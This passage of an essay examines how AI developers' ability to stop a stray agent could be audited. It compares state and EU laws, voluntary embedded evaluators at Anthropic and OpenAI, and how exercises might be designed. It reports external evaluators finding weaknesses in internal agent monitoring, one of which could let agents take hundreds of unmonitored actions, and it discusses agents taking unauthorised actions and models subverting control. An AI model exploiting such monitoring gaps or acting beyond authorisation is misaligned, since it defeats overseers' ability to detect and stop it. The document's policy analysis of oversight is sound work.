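Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, which begin on 1 January 2028. The details here come from the Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and law firms' summaries of the signed act agree with it on the main points. Each year, a developer with revenue above $500 million must hire a third party to audit its compliance. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents, and must assess the company's internal controls in detail. The developer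 then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

Whether this audit covers the response itself depends on what the developer has written. The developer must describe how it responds to critical safety incidents and comply with that description. If it has written "we will end access within ten hours", the auditor has to check whether it can, but there is much less to check if it has written only "we will respond promptly". Since a developer can incur a penalty for breaking its own framework, its lawyers will probably prefer the vaguer wording. A developer that has already published the ten-hour limit can delete it, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

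The Illinois law has other limits. Its framework covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The accounting agent's £1.2 million is a tiny fraction of the $1 billion threshold. The law gives the auditor a right to materials but no express right to interview staff or stage an exercise. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company covered.

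| | Response plan | Incident reports | Compulsory outside check | Does it reach response capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, under the code | Yes | If the Commission decides to evaluate | Possibly |
| California | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New York, from 2027 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois | Yes | Yes | Annual audit from 2028 | Only what the developer has promised |

### Evaluators inside the companies

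Developers have also volunteered for outside scrutiny. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, the two companies and four other technology firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with President Trump.

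Under the accord, each company works with an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether its controls, monitoring and detection systems function as intended. This assessment is closer to the claim about the accounting agent than anything in the state laws. But the accord is voluntary, and Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it establishes no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to set standards themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. This is a good question, though her firm sells AI audits, which gives her an interest in the answer.

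On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

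OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing monitors may have missed.
- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it.
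- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

This research is useful, but it falls short of Altman's promise. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

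Evaluators have already done some work that bears directly on response. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored (Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). METR had found several weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in March. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified this. OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public got a broad summary and didn't know what OpenAI had redacted.

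METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. These projects examine detection or the company's reasoning about risk. As publicly described, none of them measures how long staff take to stop an agent after its first unauthorised action.

### Skill, secrecy and the missing pass mark

Few people can do this work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security specialist Jacob Krell says six people can't audit a frontier lab, since keeping up with its internal documents would take most of their time. He is probably right about auditing a whole company. The investigators of the July attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Timing one response, though, is a far smaller job, and it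 relies on skills that security testers and emergency planners already have.

Independence is harder to arrange, because developers choose their evaluators and sometimes do other business with them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two already ran a joint business group. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Illinois bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids fees that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still picks the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Having a regulator assign the auditor would help more than these rules do.

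Companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes discussions about having employees watch embedded teams, and OpenAI had staff accompany the two researchers who tested its monitoring. An auditor who needs an escort will find it hard to start an unannounced exercise at two on a Sunday morning. METR's team at Anthropic is much better placed to do so because it already has laptops and desks there.

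Most of the secrets are irrelevant to this audit, because the auditor needs clocks, staff rotas and logs, not a model's architecture. Two of Anthropic's other exclusions could matter, though. An accounting agent's logs would be full of customer data, and if lawyers lead the investigation of a serious incident, the best description of it may be legally privileged. Using a dummy account avoids the first problem, but only in exercises.

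Exercises can also do damage. If the engineer believes the alert, he may shut down a customer's agents or a training run that is expensive to restart. The auditor could let the stop command take effect on a small job and, for the expensive run, have software record the order without carrying it out. This would still show whether the engineer was willing to give the order. It wouldn't reveal a fault that affects only large runs, so the developer should also order a real stop when a large run is due to pause anyway.

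The auditor also has no agreed standard yet for how quickly a developer should stop a stray agent, although Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices. She can hold the developer to its own limit of ten hours, as financial supervisors do with the limits that banks choose. But a cautious developer that promises two hours and takes three would then fail, while a careless one that promises three days would pass easily. A regulator could begin by requiring every developer to publish its measured stopping time next to its estimate of the time to unacceptable harm, which would let outsiders see how generous each limit was.

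Finally, disclosure may make people less candid. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak (CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, an engineer who has followed the story may hesitate before telling an auditor that he would ring the head of sales. Companies also have a reason to hold back, because each incident they record could later appear in a lawsuit.

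Illinois exempts incident reports from freedom of information requests, protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and requires large developers to offer anonymous internal reporting. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A regulator could also penalise developers for concealing failed exercises, but not for failures they report and fix.

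### A failed exercise is stronger evidence than a pass

Auditing is worth doing now because one or two people have already found serious weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring, in about three weeks each time. Neither project needed a theory of how models think. An auditor also may not need 300 trials to disprove the ten-hour promise. If the planted program runs for 30 hours before anyone notices, that one failure shows the promise is false for that kind of incident.

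The case against is that a pass would be far weaker evidence, and the public may not notice the difference. A company's customers or board may hear only that somebody independent has looked. Krell warns of "sampling error dressed up as assurance". Mother Jones argues in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI keeps the final say over much of what its assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms largely support the criticism. METR has been careful about how its own work is labelled. It said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, and in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its pilot with several companies "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

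Infrequent audits make this worse. If the finding about the accounting agent lapses after ten weeks and audits are yearly, the developer has no valid result for the other 42 weeks, though it can still display the report.

Both arguments are sound, and they support using audits mainly to catch false claims. The developer would run most of the exercises, and the auditor would check a sample and run some unannounced exercises herself. In Illinois, this might not need a new law. If a developer wrote the exercises and their expiry dates into its framework, its auditor would have to check, from 2028, that the developer had held the exercises.
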